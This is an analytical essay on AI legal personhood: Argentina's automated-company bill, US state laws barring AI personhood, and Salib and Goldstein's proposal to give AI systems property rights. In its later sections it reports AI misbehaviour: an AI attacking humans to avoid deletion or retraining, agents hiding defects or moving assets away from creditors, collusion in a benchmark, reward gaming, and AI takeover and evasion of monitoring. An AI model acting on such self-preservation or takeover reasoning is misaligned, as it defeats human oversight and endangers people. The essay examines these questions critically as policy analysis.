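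The claim about shareholders is true in a narrow sense, because another company could own all the shares in an automated company, and no human would have to appear on the list of shareholders. Ordinary subsidiaries already work this way. The bill does not make an AI system a legal person, so an agent could not hold the shares itself, and a DAO would have to identify its members. PYMNTS reported that Milei's article said companies must disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, a requirement that would make little sense for a company with no owners.

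The automated company leaves more room for doubt than the DAO. The bill would allow a business in which the automated system handles "decision-making and the execution of operations", according to the Buenos Aires Herald. If software can make every decision, a human director might have nothing to do except sign. The dispute that followed was largely about whether anyone could be held to account in a company with such a director, or with none.

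### Harari and Milei

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the Financial Times, arguing that legal status would let AI systems into finance and politics without a human who could be held responsible. Companies already have legal rights, but people make their decisions, and a court can send those people to prison. An AI system might exploit legal loopholes or take dangerous risks without fearing prison.

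Harari's example was the Dutch East India Company, which Milei had earlier used as a favourable comparison. In 1619 the company burned down the port of Jayakarta, now Jakarta. It built Batavia in its place and ruled the region as a private empire. Harari warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia". Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, sided with Harari, writing that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

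Milei replied on 18 June in Official Communiqué 149, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026). He argued that victims can claim against a legal person's "net worth", and that the riskier AI-run firms are, the greater the need for such a fund. The state could also fine the company, seize its assets or dissolve it. He wrote that humans look for loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron, the American energy firm that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

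Enron is an awkward example for Milei because its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, spent about twelve years in custody, the kind of punishment Harari thinks an AI-run company would escape. Milei promised that autonomous firms would face the same penalties as firms whose human managers break the law, but only a person can serve a prison sentence.

Milei has a better answer to the Dutch example: he blames the state for the abuse, because it had given the company the power to wage war, govern territory and make treaties. An Argentine vending company would have none of these powers. The example is also weak evidence that accountable humans prevent abuse, because the Dutch company had seventeen human directors in the Netherlands and human officers in Asia. Harari could reply that a rich company can lobby for powers it was not originally given. That danger is real, but it also applies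 to companies run by people.

The communiqué also predicts that AI will lower the cost of starting a business and so produce many small, competing firms. It may be right about the number of companies, but copies of one AI model could manage thousands of them. If those copies made the same mistakes, or colluded as some models did in Vending-Bench, the number of companies would overstate the competition between them.

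### A million dollars of damage

Both arguments are easier to judge with a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose an automated company sells batteries for electric bicycles and has 100,000 dollars. A faulty batch starts fires in ten homes and does 100,000 dollars of damage to each, or 1 million in all. The table compares what each household could collect under four arrangements, assuming that the seller is liable and has no other creditors. The trader in the second and third rows has 100,000 dollars in the business and 400,000 in personal savings. (All the amounts are invented.)

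| Seller of the batteries | Who owes the money | Each household collects |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that nobody can trace to a person | Nobody the households can find | $0 |
| A trader who uses an agent without forming a company | The trader, without limit | $50,000 |
| The same trader's automated company | The company | $10,000 |
| An automated company with $900,000 of insurance | The company and its insurer | $100,000 |

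Milei wrote that he would much rather have a net worth to claim against than "no protection at all". He is comparing the third row with the first. But an untraceable agent is unlikely to become a company under this bill, because a DAO needs a named promoter, identified members and disclosed beneficial owners. Those who register will mostly be people a court could already find. Some would move from the second row to the third, which would cost each household 40,000 dollars. Others already trade through an ordinary company, so their victims would get about the same as before.

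A more convincing version of his argument is that someone who faces unlimited liability, as the token holders in *Sarcuni* did, may hide or move abroad. Limited liability might persuade that person to register openly, and then the households would get 10,000 dollars each instead of nothing. Nobody has good data yet on how often this would happen.

A human director would not fill the gap either. If the director had acted carelessly but had little money, the households would still collect roughly 10,000 dollars each. Harari's accountable human would help mainly before the fire, because a director who might go to prison has a personal reason to test the batteries.

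Milei thinks the AI would be careful anyway. He noted that Harari had also said bankruptcy is the equivalent of death for an AI, and that an AI would do everything to avoid it. Milei reasoned that an executive risks prison at worst, so an AI that risks death should be more cautious.

Suppose the chance of a bad batch is 5%, and a 20,000-dollar test would cut it to 1%. The test prevents 40,000 dollars of expected damage (4% of 1 million dollars), so it is worth doing. But the company can lose only its 100,000 dollars, so the test reduces its own expected loss by only 4,000 dollars. A company that cares only about money will skip the test. The economist Steven Shavell described this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof" problem, and it affects companies run by humans too.

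If the AI also values the company's survival, it will pay for the test when

test cost < reduction in risk × (company's assets + value placed on survival)

With these numbers, the AI would have to value survival at more than $400,000, four times everything the company owns. Some agents might, depending on their training and instructions, which company law does not directly control. The model would also still exist after the company ended. It could be managing a thousand other companies, and its operator could start another the next day.

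An AI agent's strong wish to survive could make things worse after the fires. The company now owes ten times what it owns, so paying what it owes would bankrupt it. An agent that would do anything to avoid bankruptcy has a reason to hide the faulty batch, move money out of creditors' reach or take a wild gamble. Harari's two claims are consistent because an AI might be undeterred by the threat of prison and still behave recklessly out of fear of insolvency.

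Dissolving the company would stop it from making new contracts in its own name, but someone would still have to switch off the software. If the software could access the company's wallet before a court did, it could also spend the remaining funds.

### A stricter bill

A separate bill published by Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, *RÉGIMEN DE MODERNIZACIÓN SOCIETARIA, JURISDICCIÓN ÁGIL Y RESPONSABILIDAD HUMANA (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies with limited liability. But it would require each one to have a human compliance officer living in Argentina, who would answer for the system's lawful operation and for the company's obligations to tax authorities, workers and consumers.

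If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, the bill would suspend limited liability for debts that arose during the vacancy. Managers, and any owners who had agreed to the vacancy or tolerated it, would owe those debts personally. The protection would return for later debts once the company filled the post. This gives owners a much stronger incentive to fill the post than the American 90-day rule that Bayern wanted to contract out of, because their own money is at stake.

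Automated companies above a certain size or level of risk would also have to insure against harm to outsiders. That could put the battery company's victims in the last row of the table. However, regulations would set the threshold and the smallest businesses would be exempt, so a company with 100,000 dollars might not have to insure. Regulators could also demand minimum capital, a guarantee or insurance for activities that put outsiders at particular risk, such as finance, health care and construction. This power would not cover ordinary shops, and a battery seller might count as one.

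The stricter bill deals with anonymous DAOs more directly. If a DAO had no human contact and no identifiable owners, anyone who had run its program in practice or profited from it would have unlimited liability for its debts. A victim would still have to find one of these people, but would not have to prove that the person was formally a member or partner.

Companies would have to keep records that let a court reconstruct important automated decisions. Registering the AI system would be voluntary, but if a company did so, its human officer would be presumed to have acted carefully. This presumption could protect an officer who had registered a system without understanding it, although a victim could try to rebut it.

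A company might also choose a human officer because that person has no savings. The officer could take the job for a small monthly fee, and an unlimited claim against them would be worth very little. The threat of prosecution might still matter to them, as Harari argues, but only if they had enough authority over the system to prevent the harm.

### The bill in the Senate

The government's bill went first to the Senate's General Legislation Committee, where Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister and the bill's main sponsor, defended it on 24 June. According to *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026), he saw no reason to think that non-human companies would be less safe. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reported that objections at that stage concerned liability, state oversight,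 money laundering and jobs.

The bill then stalled until the governing bloc revived it in August, as Ybarra (2026) described in *Senado*. Twelve speakers addressed the committee on 11 August. Senado de la Nación's *CON ABOGADOS Y EMPRENDEDORES, CONTINUÓ EL TRATAMIENTO SOBRE LA LEY GENERAL* records a blunt attack by Ricardo Nissen, a company lawyer, on the whole bill, not just its AI provisions. He agreed that the 1972 law needed replacing but said that this bill would only limit business owners' liability and let them "answer for nothing".

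Matías Álvarez, who heads the anti-money-laundering agency, disagreed and told senators that the bill would strengthen existing controls. The technology lawyer Sebastián Heredia Querro warned that Argentine entrepreneurs were leaving for places such as Delaware, whose laws suited them better. He presented the competition for company registrations that LoPucki worried about as a reason for Argentina to join in.

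La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026) reports that on 19 August the committee's vice-chair, Daniel Bensusán, objected that nobody would answer for harm done by an AI company. He overstated the problem, because victims could claim against the company's own assets. But in the battery example those assets cover only a tenth of the damage.

At the same meeting, the governing bloc's Senate leader, Patricia Bullrich, announced as a concession that automated companies would need a responsible person. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) called this a retreat from companies without human participation. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concluded that a fully automated company would no longer be possible.

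That conclusion may be premature. Bullrich spoke of "physical" people taking responsibility, but she also said the management body should include at least one *legal* person able to control the automated systems. If the final wording lets a company fill that role, the battery company could appoint a second company with 1,000 dollars as its responsible person, and each household would collect at most another 100 dollars. The rules for that second company, which might itself be automated, would determine whether a human had to be involved. The stricter bill avoids this problem by requiring a human.

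On 20 August the bill was still in committee, with several more weeks of hearings expected. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it since, and it was probably still pending in early December 2026, though its exact status is unconfirmed. Both chambers must approve it before it becomes law, and the final wording of Bullrich's amendment is not settled.

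## American state laws that deny AI systems personhood and property

Argentina's bill would make a company, not its software, responsible for what an AI agent does. In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option was to make the most sophisticated robots themselves "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" (quoted in Ehrett, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*). Such a robot would presumably have needed its own money or insurance, or the victim would have had nothing to collect.

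More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They thought the Parliament had overrated what robots could do, partly under the influence of science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. A robot with a human being's status could claim dignity and pay, while a company's status presupposes humans who direct it. (Bayern's zero-member company would be an exception, if courts accept it.)

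The European Commission never proposed electronic personality. In October 2020 the European Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

### Four laws about who is a person

No American state has made an AI system a legal person, and four have passed laws to prevent it. Idaho passed the first, mainly to stop animals and rivers from becoming legal persons. Tammy Nichols, the state representative behind the law, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, argued that the law would protect people's right to own and control animals, natural resources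 and technology.

The law, titled *Personhood Status* in the 2023 Idaho Code, denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". It does not affect companies or other entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022. This exception does not expressly cover a company formed in 2024, but a court would hardly read the law as denying personhood to newer companies.

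North Dakota only changed the definition of a "person" in its state code. Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, the term covers individuals, organisations and public bodies, but not AI systems. The change took effect on 12 April 2023, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries* (2023). An earlier draft of the bill would also have denied personhood to corporations, except those that already had it.

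The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars a "governmental entity" from granting AI legal personhood or recognising it as a legal person. The ban also covers ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which sues on behalf of animals, has challenged the law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*.

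Tennessee's law of April 2026 is the only one of the four that deals solely with machines. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, it excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person". The version described in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* would also have excluded them from the definition of "life".

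Alexander and Caviola (2026), who oppose these laws, expect them to have little immediate effect because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. The laws mainly constrain judges, who might otherwise have recognised an AI system as a person in a future lawsuit.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, covers property in much more detail. Under the bill, AI systems could not be recognised as legal entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" any property, including bank accounts, intellectual property and digital assets. The bill would attribute whatever an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Appointing an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company would have no legal effect. Marrying one would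 also have no legal effect, so an AI system could not inherit property as a spouse.

The attribution rule is written for a single responsible person. But when different firms train a model, build an agent with it and deploy the agent, each firm fits the description, and the bill does not rank them. Their contracts with each other would usually determine which firm is responsible.

The bill defines an AI system's "owner" as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates it. A creator would find it harder to escape responsibility by disowning an agent, because he would still count as an owner. But he could argue that he no longer "directed or employed" the agent, which is the bill's test for who is responsible for harm.

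The bill would also let victims collect damages from the people behind an underfunded company. The households in the battery example might each collect 50,000 dollars instead of 10,000 if they could prove that the owner had deliberately underfunded the automated company to avoid paying damages. American courts can already hold owners liable in some cases like this, and proving what an owner intended is difficult. Still, this clause is probably more relevant to the risk of people using AI companies as liability shields than anything in the four enacted laws.

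### Three agents under these laws

Suppose an agent has the only key to a wallet containing $10,000 of ether. None of the enacted laws stops it from spending the ether, because the blockchain checks the signature and not the signer's legal status. Ohio's bill wouldn't stop it either, but would attribute the ether to whoever is responsible for the agent. A creditor of that person could then more easily prove who owned the ether, but a court judgment could not give the creditor the key.

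*Ohio House Bill 469*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a harder case. An agent whose creator is dead or unknown has harmed someone, holds several million dollars in bitcoin and offers to pay if a court orders it to. No court could give that order under the bill, which voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable. According to the post, the agent would have immunity and no reason to stop.

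Most of this problem would exist without the bill, because courts already cannot hear a claim against something that is not a legal person. If the creator is dead, the bitcoin might be attributed to his estate, which the victim could sue. If nobody can identify the creator, the victim probably has no one to sue. The agent could pay the victim without a court order, but the payment would be voluntary.

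The laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee would not affect an agent that makes the decisions for an LLC, because the LLC is the legal person and these laws do not deal with who runs it. Changing the definition of "person" does not by itself stop a company from following a program's instructions, although the sponsors of Tennessee's bill mentioned robot chief executives as a reason for it.

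Under the Ohio bill, the agent could not be the LLC's manager. If it ordered $3,000 worth of snacks anyway, the supplier would probably still have a contract, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act does not require the software to hold any office. The bill also would not prohibit a human manager from approving everything the agent suggests.

The owners could instead form the LLC in another state, whose rules on management would normally apply. According to the LessWrong post, Ohio probably could not refuse to recognise such a company on the grounds that its director is an AI system. The post cites Supreme Court cases that limit how states may treat outside companies, but notes that these cases, which concerned taxes and access to federal courts, are not close analogies.

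In the simplest case, an agent resells a kettle through its user's account. No state's law prevents this, and the user still owns the profit. On its most natural reading, Ohio's bill would also make the user the owner, because the user operates the agent, but its wording also fits the company that developed the agent.

| What the agent does | Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee | Ohio's bill |
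|---|---|---|
| Holds the only key to a wallet | Not blocked | Not blocked in practice; the coins are attributed to a responsible person, if there is one |
| Makes an LLC's decisions | Not blocked | Cannot hold office, but a human manager can follow its advice |
| Trades through its user's account | Not blocked | Not blocked |

### Could payment software still control an account?

The word "controlling" worries some of the bill's critics because the bill defines AI so broadly. The definition covers any software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", including problem solving, and produce outputs from data or rules. Cory Scott, a cybersecurity specialist at Cleveland State University, pointed out that this would include spellcheck and GPS navigation, as Evans (2025) reports in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*. Ehrett, who likes the bill's general approach, also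 thinks it would apply to nearly everything "from calculators on up".

Ordinary payment software controls money in practice. A payroll program sends out wages, and a bank's fraud filter can block a card. The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* argues that if Ohio declares such software incapable of controlling property, smart contracts that hold and release digital assets could become legally void.

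That reading goes too far. The bill would prevent AI systems from being recognised as *legal entities* capable of control, but a payroll program does not need that recognition to pay wages. The clauses on marriage and company offices declare certain acts void, but the property clause does not. The official summary, Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), also describes the clause as a limit on the status an AI system can have. An employer could therefore keep using the program, and its wage payments would remain valid.

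The attribution rule is a bigger drafting problem because it applies to "all assets" that an AI system manages, not just those it earns. If a brokerage's software manages a customer's retirement savings, the literal text attributes the savings to the brokerage, which is responsible for the software. If the brokerage went bankrupt, its creditors might try to claim the savings. A court would very likely avoid this result, but the legislature could prevent the argument by adding a sentence that protects existing owners.

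The bill's oversight rule might affect payment firms more. Anyone who runs an AI system that could affect people's property would have to maintain "proper oversight and control", which the bill does not define.

### Where the bills stand

Ohio's bill will probably expire at the end of 2026. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025 but no vote. TechNet, a lobby group whose members include leading AI firms, told the committee that the liability rules were "an existential risk" for developers. Claggett promised to narrow the definition of AI. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 9 November 2026) reported that the state was unlikely to meet the December deadline.

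Alexander and Caviola count twelve states where legislators have introduced bills of this kind since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, but Oklahoma was not among the four states with such a law in September. Missouri's *HB 1769* closely resembles Ohio's bill, and bills in Washington and South Carolina copy Utah's list of eleven categories. The Washington bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights.

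In September, Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative in Kentucky, announced a bill focused on crime, under which AI could not be considered a person or used to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. The bill would presumably not affect any of the three agents unless someone used one to commit a crime.

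In December 2025, President Trump signed an order calling for states to stop regulating AI on their own, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The order did not address personhood, and Tennessee passed its law four months later.

### Are the laws premature?

Many sponsors want to stop companies from blaming their software. Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, told SAN that AI must not be a person so that companies "can't shift off any accidents" onto it. Claggett wants courts to be clear that the human is responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Some sponsors also give religious reasons. Claggett says only humans are made in God's image, and Tennessee's Senate sponsor wanted a line between machines and "God-created life". In Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*, North Dakota's sponsor, Cole Christensen,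 gave as his reason that groups such as the World Economic Forum were trying to phase out Congress and the state legislatures.

The worry about blame is reasonable, but a company cannot currently pass its debts to an AI system, because the system cannot owe anything. The enacted laws protect against a future change in that rule, but they do not stop a company from putting an agent in a subsidiary with $1,000 in the bank. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, agrees that AI personhood would cause liability problems, but told SAN that settling whether a chatbot is a product or a service would be more useful, since the liability rules are very different.

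Alexander and Caviola argue that legislators should keep their options open. An agent with goals of its own needs money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of a court taking these away might give it a reason to obey the law. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property rights rests on a similar idea. A ban passed now could be hard to undo if the idea turned out to be right. In the Regulatory Review article, Tony Rost of an organisation called The Harder Problem suggests a ten-year expiry date, or a compulsory review if scientists' understanding of AI minds changes substantially.

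Supporters of the laws can reasonably reply that denying AI systems legal status now may be easier to reverse than granting it. A legislature can repeal a statute by an ordinary vote, and until it does, elected representatives rather than a judge in a single case decide whether AI systems get legal status. Taking rights away from AI systems that already owned property might be much harder, because they could spend some of it on lobbying. An expiry date would preserve most of this advantage, though it would also give companies that wanted AI personhood a fixed date to plan their lobbying around.

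The Ohio and Missouri bills' declarations that AI is not sentient are harder to defend. Alexander and Simon (2025) point out in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* that a legislature can forbid people to marry animals without declaring that animals have no feelings. The declarations are also unnecessary for a ban on AI property, since a company owns property without being conscious, and a legislature can refuse ownership to a conscious being. Ehrett, on the other side of the debate, thinks the declarations suggest that AI is more than a tool, because nobody felt a need to pass laws clarifying that hammers are not persons.

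Alexander and Caviola accept that legal rights could help a rogue AI system accumulate wealth at people's expense, but add that a powerful enough system might do so without rights. An ownerless agent without legal personhood cannot enforce a loan or a lease, but this was already true before any of these laws passed. An agent that runs a company can enforce such contracts in the company's name.

They suggest narrower bans instead, such as on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. A ban on account access would address the actual risk more directly than a definition of "person" does. It would have to distinguish between an agent that uses a customer's account and one that has its own, to avoid outlawing the shopping agents that millions of people have connected to their accounts.

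## Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher in Hong Kong, propose that some AI systems should be able to hold property, enforce contracts and sue people who harm them. Ohio's bill, by contrast, would prevent AI systems from owning anything. Salib and Goldstein's reason is human safety rather than fairness to machines, because they think an AI with something to lose from a war with humans is less likely to start one.

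Salib and Goldstein have in mind AI systems more capable than the shopkeepers Claudius and Luna. Such a system has goals that conflict with people's, can predict how people will react to its actions, and has "moderate power", meaning it might win a fight with humanity but could also lose. People can reliably control a low-power AI whatever its goals, while a high-power AI could reliably defeat humanity. The system need not be conscious, as long as it acts to achieve goals and responds to incentives.

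Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to have goals that conflict with people's because developers instil goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour in training. In one experiment, developers rewarded an agent for hitting targets along a boat race course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Instrumental convergence could cause conflict even if people approved of the AI's final goal.

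### Why each side attacks

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that built it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has a good reason to delete it, and the courts and police would back the company. An AI that foresees this has a reason to act first against the company and anyone who might take its side.

Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between AIs and humans as a two-player game. Each player can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Shutting an AI down, retraining it and taking total control of it all count as attacks. Each cell of the payoff table lists the AI's payoff first.

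| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither did.

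Salib and Goldstein invented the numbers in their model, and only the order of the numbers matters. They assume that a winner takes resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that attacking is better than having to defend. If an attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would do better to ignore a peaceful opponent, and peace would be possible without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other models are reasonable, and say they chose this one partly because it makes conflict the hardest to escape.

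Threatening the AI with punishment, such as a fine or a court order, would not help because it already expects people to delete it if they can.

### Protection from harm

Lawmakers could instead forbid companies to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent. People who worry that AI systems may suffer often have rights like these in mind. But a company could still make the AI work for it all day, so the AI would not be free to pursue its own goals.

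In this version of the game, humans exploit the AI instead of destroying it. If the AI obeys, it gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI obeys because attacking would bring it only 1,000, and humans keep exploiting it because leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000. Treating the AI more kindly would be dangerous for humans, because if they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

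This peace also depends on the exact payoffs. Humans have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, and they prefer this arrangement only if they keep more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. The total in the original table is 5,000, but if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, no amount of protection would work.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI would believe the promise. Protecting the AI is a burden on humans, so they always have a reason to stop later. If they expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack while they can still win, as Sparta did when it feared the rise of Athens. This objection is a little too strong, because democracies do keep some burdensome promises, such as giving a fair trial to people whom nearly everyone believes guilty. But voters may find it harder to imagine themselves as an obsolete language model than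 as a defendant.

### From one war to many trades

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might offer people a vaccine formula in return for some of their computing time, which it needs for its own goals. Without enforceable contracts, each side does best by taking what the other provides and giving nothing back. Salib and Goldstein give payoffs for a single trade with and without a court to enforce it.

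| What happens | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One side cheats | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the victim | 2 each |
| Neither side performs | 1 each | 1 each |

When a party that breaks a contract has to pay damages, each side does better by keeping the contract, whatever the other does. Courts could not enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs this way, because a successful attack would leave no court to sue in. The proposal therefore replaces the treaty with many small contracts that courts can enforce, such as one for a vaccine formula.

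A gain of 3 is tiny compared with 5,000, but the two sides can trade again, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001. The game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side will trade if it expects the other to trade, but will still attack if it expects an attack, so some trust is necessary. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks humans are at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a likelihood of about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, while they could still exploit the AI without consequences. Giving up those profits would be good evidence that people meant to keep trading.

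Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims was associated with less religious conflict, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies also find that countries that trade more fight less, though Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

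### How patient the AI must be

The 1,667 trades count equally in this calculation, however late they come. Salib and Goldstein write that if the players cared less about later trades, they would generally just need more of them. This is true only up to a point. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth

3 ÷ (1 − d)

which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value next year's trades at about 80% or more of this year's. An AI that expected a successor to replace it within months, or that had a deadline, might not be that patient. Larger or more frequent trades would make the condition easier to meet.

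In the model, an attacker also ends up with a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if the attack cancelled its earlier profits. A real AI could presumably keep what it had earned, so it would weigh the 5,000 only against the trades still to come, and the 1,667 it had already made would not deter it from attacking. Salib and Goldstein assume that the trading has no fixed end, but trade deters an attack only if it also stays profitable, which depends on people always having something worth buying.

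### What the rights include

Contracts are useless to an AI if someone can take the proceeds, so it needs property rights too. It must also be able to sue over torts, which are wrongs such as damaging someone's property. If people could legally wreck an AI's servers, their offers to it would resemble threats. As a historical example of insecure property discouraging trade, Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of rich merchants of Jewish descent and made foreign merchants reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones.

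The proposal would not give an AI the right to copy itself, improve its own abilities or keep its activities private, because any of these could quickly make it more powerful. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should be able to vote. They point out that immigrants and foreign companies often have secure property without the vote, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of their trade.

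Under the proposal, the illustrator hired by an ownerless agent could sue the agent itself, but she could not collect from a wallet whose only key was inside a sealed chip. A law that let AI systems own property would therefore also have to require them to keep enough of it where a court could seize it to pay such claims.

### What people could sell to a stronger AI

People might have something to sell even to an AI that was better than them at everything. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer hires him because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. The accountant has a comparative advantage because, although he is slower, he gives up less by doing the work.

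An AI short of advanced chips could pay people to maintain its servers instead of using those chips to control repair robots. Both sides would gain, because people do not need AI chips to live. If the AI were instead short of energy, which people do need, it would save electricity by doing the repairs itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

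Comparative advantage implies that an AI can gain by hiring people, but not that it would gain more than by taking what they own. Suppose it makes 100 a year from human labour but could make 150 a year from the land and electricity those people use. It would do better by taking those resources unless the losses from a fight would outweigh the gain, so the argument depends on how well people could defend themselves.

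### An AI that would probably win

Salib and Goldstein use a hypothetical war to illustrate the losses from fighting. The war destroys 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% on average (half of the remaining 80%), so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that.

A stronger AI would still have a reason to make a deal, but the terms would be worse for humans. If it had a 90% chance of winning a war, it could expect 72% from fighting and humans 8%. A peaceful split would then leave humans with 8% to 28%. Humans who foresaw this might prefer to attack while the odds were still even and they could expect 40%.

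Salib and Goldstein think trade removes this temptation by making everyone richer. That could happen, but the gains would have to be large. Total resources would have to grow by 43% for a 28% share to be worth what 40% was worth before, and fivefold for an 8% share. Decades of trade might achieve this, but it is much less likely if the AI's chance of victory rises from even to near certain in a year.

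If an AI could win a war against people without losing anything, and needed nothing from them, giving it rights would not help. Salib and Goldstein write of this case, "We are dead either way." They argue that such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, with weapons that killed people before they could respond and left everything else intact. But a much less powerful AI could still prefer war if it stood to gain a lot by winning and little from further trade.

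Salib and Goldstein suggest making sure that an AI would lose a lot by going to war with humans. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would help. So would a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, since people could manage without those chips more easily than an AI could. But that system could go off by mistake, and it would be an obvious first target for an AI planning an attack.

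### Courts and copies

The proposal needs courts that will rule against humans as well as AIs. Salib and Goldstein concede that neither side can credibly promise not to take over the courts. They rely on judges, police officers and companies usually following written law, at least in the medium term. An AI would have less reason to trust a court if a legislature could cancel the AI's rights the next day, and a person would have less reason to if the AI had paid for the legislators' campaigns.

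Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as one player, which they think may be realistic because copies with the same goals could act as a single decision-maker. But each copy could own its property separately. If 1,000 copies had $10,000 each and one of them did $1 million of damage, the victim could collect only $10,000, although the copies had $10 million between them. A law could make copies liable for each other's debts, but someone would have to establish which systems were copies, and whether a slightly retrained one still counted. Salib and Goldstein do not settle how to count AI systems.

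Humans do not act as a single player either. A company that spent a billion dollars training an AI would lose much of its return if the law let the AI keep its earnings, so the company might ignore the law or move abroad. Companies might also decide not to build such AIs, which many opponents of AI rights would welcome.

### Money for a later war

An AI could spend years trading peacefully and then use its savings to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make people less safe if a moderate-power AI could use its wealth to become a high-power one. They argue that war with a moderate-power AI is practically certain without rights, so at worst the rights would delay it.

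This answer holds only if the first table is right. Suppose instead that without rights there is a 30% chance of war, and that humans would lose half of such wars, giving them a 15% chance of losing. If rights prevented every early war but gave the AI a 20% chance of becoming strong enough to win later, humans would be in more danger with rights than without them.

To reduce that chance, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. It might have to log how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of its weights. Penalties would depend on how much a violation could have helped the AI escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. An AI with property would have something to lose, but these duties work only if people can detect violations. OpenAI has found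 GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

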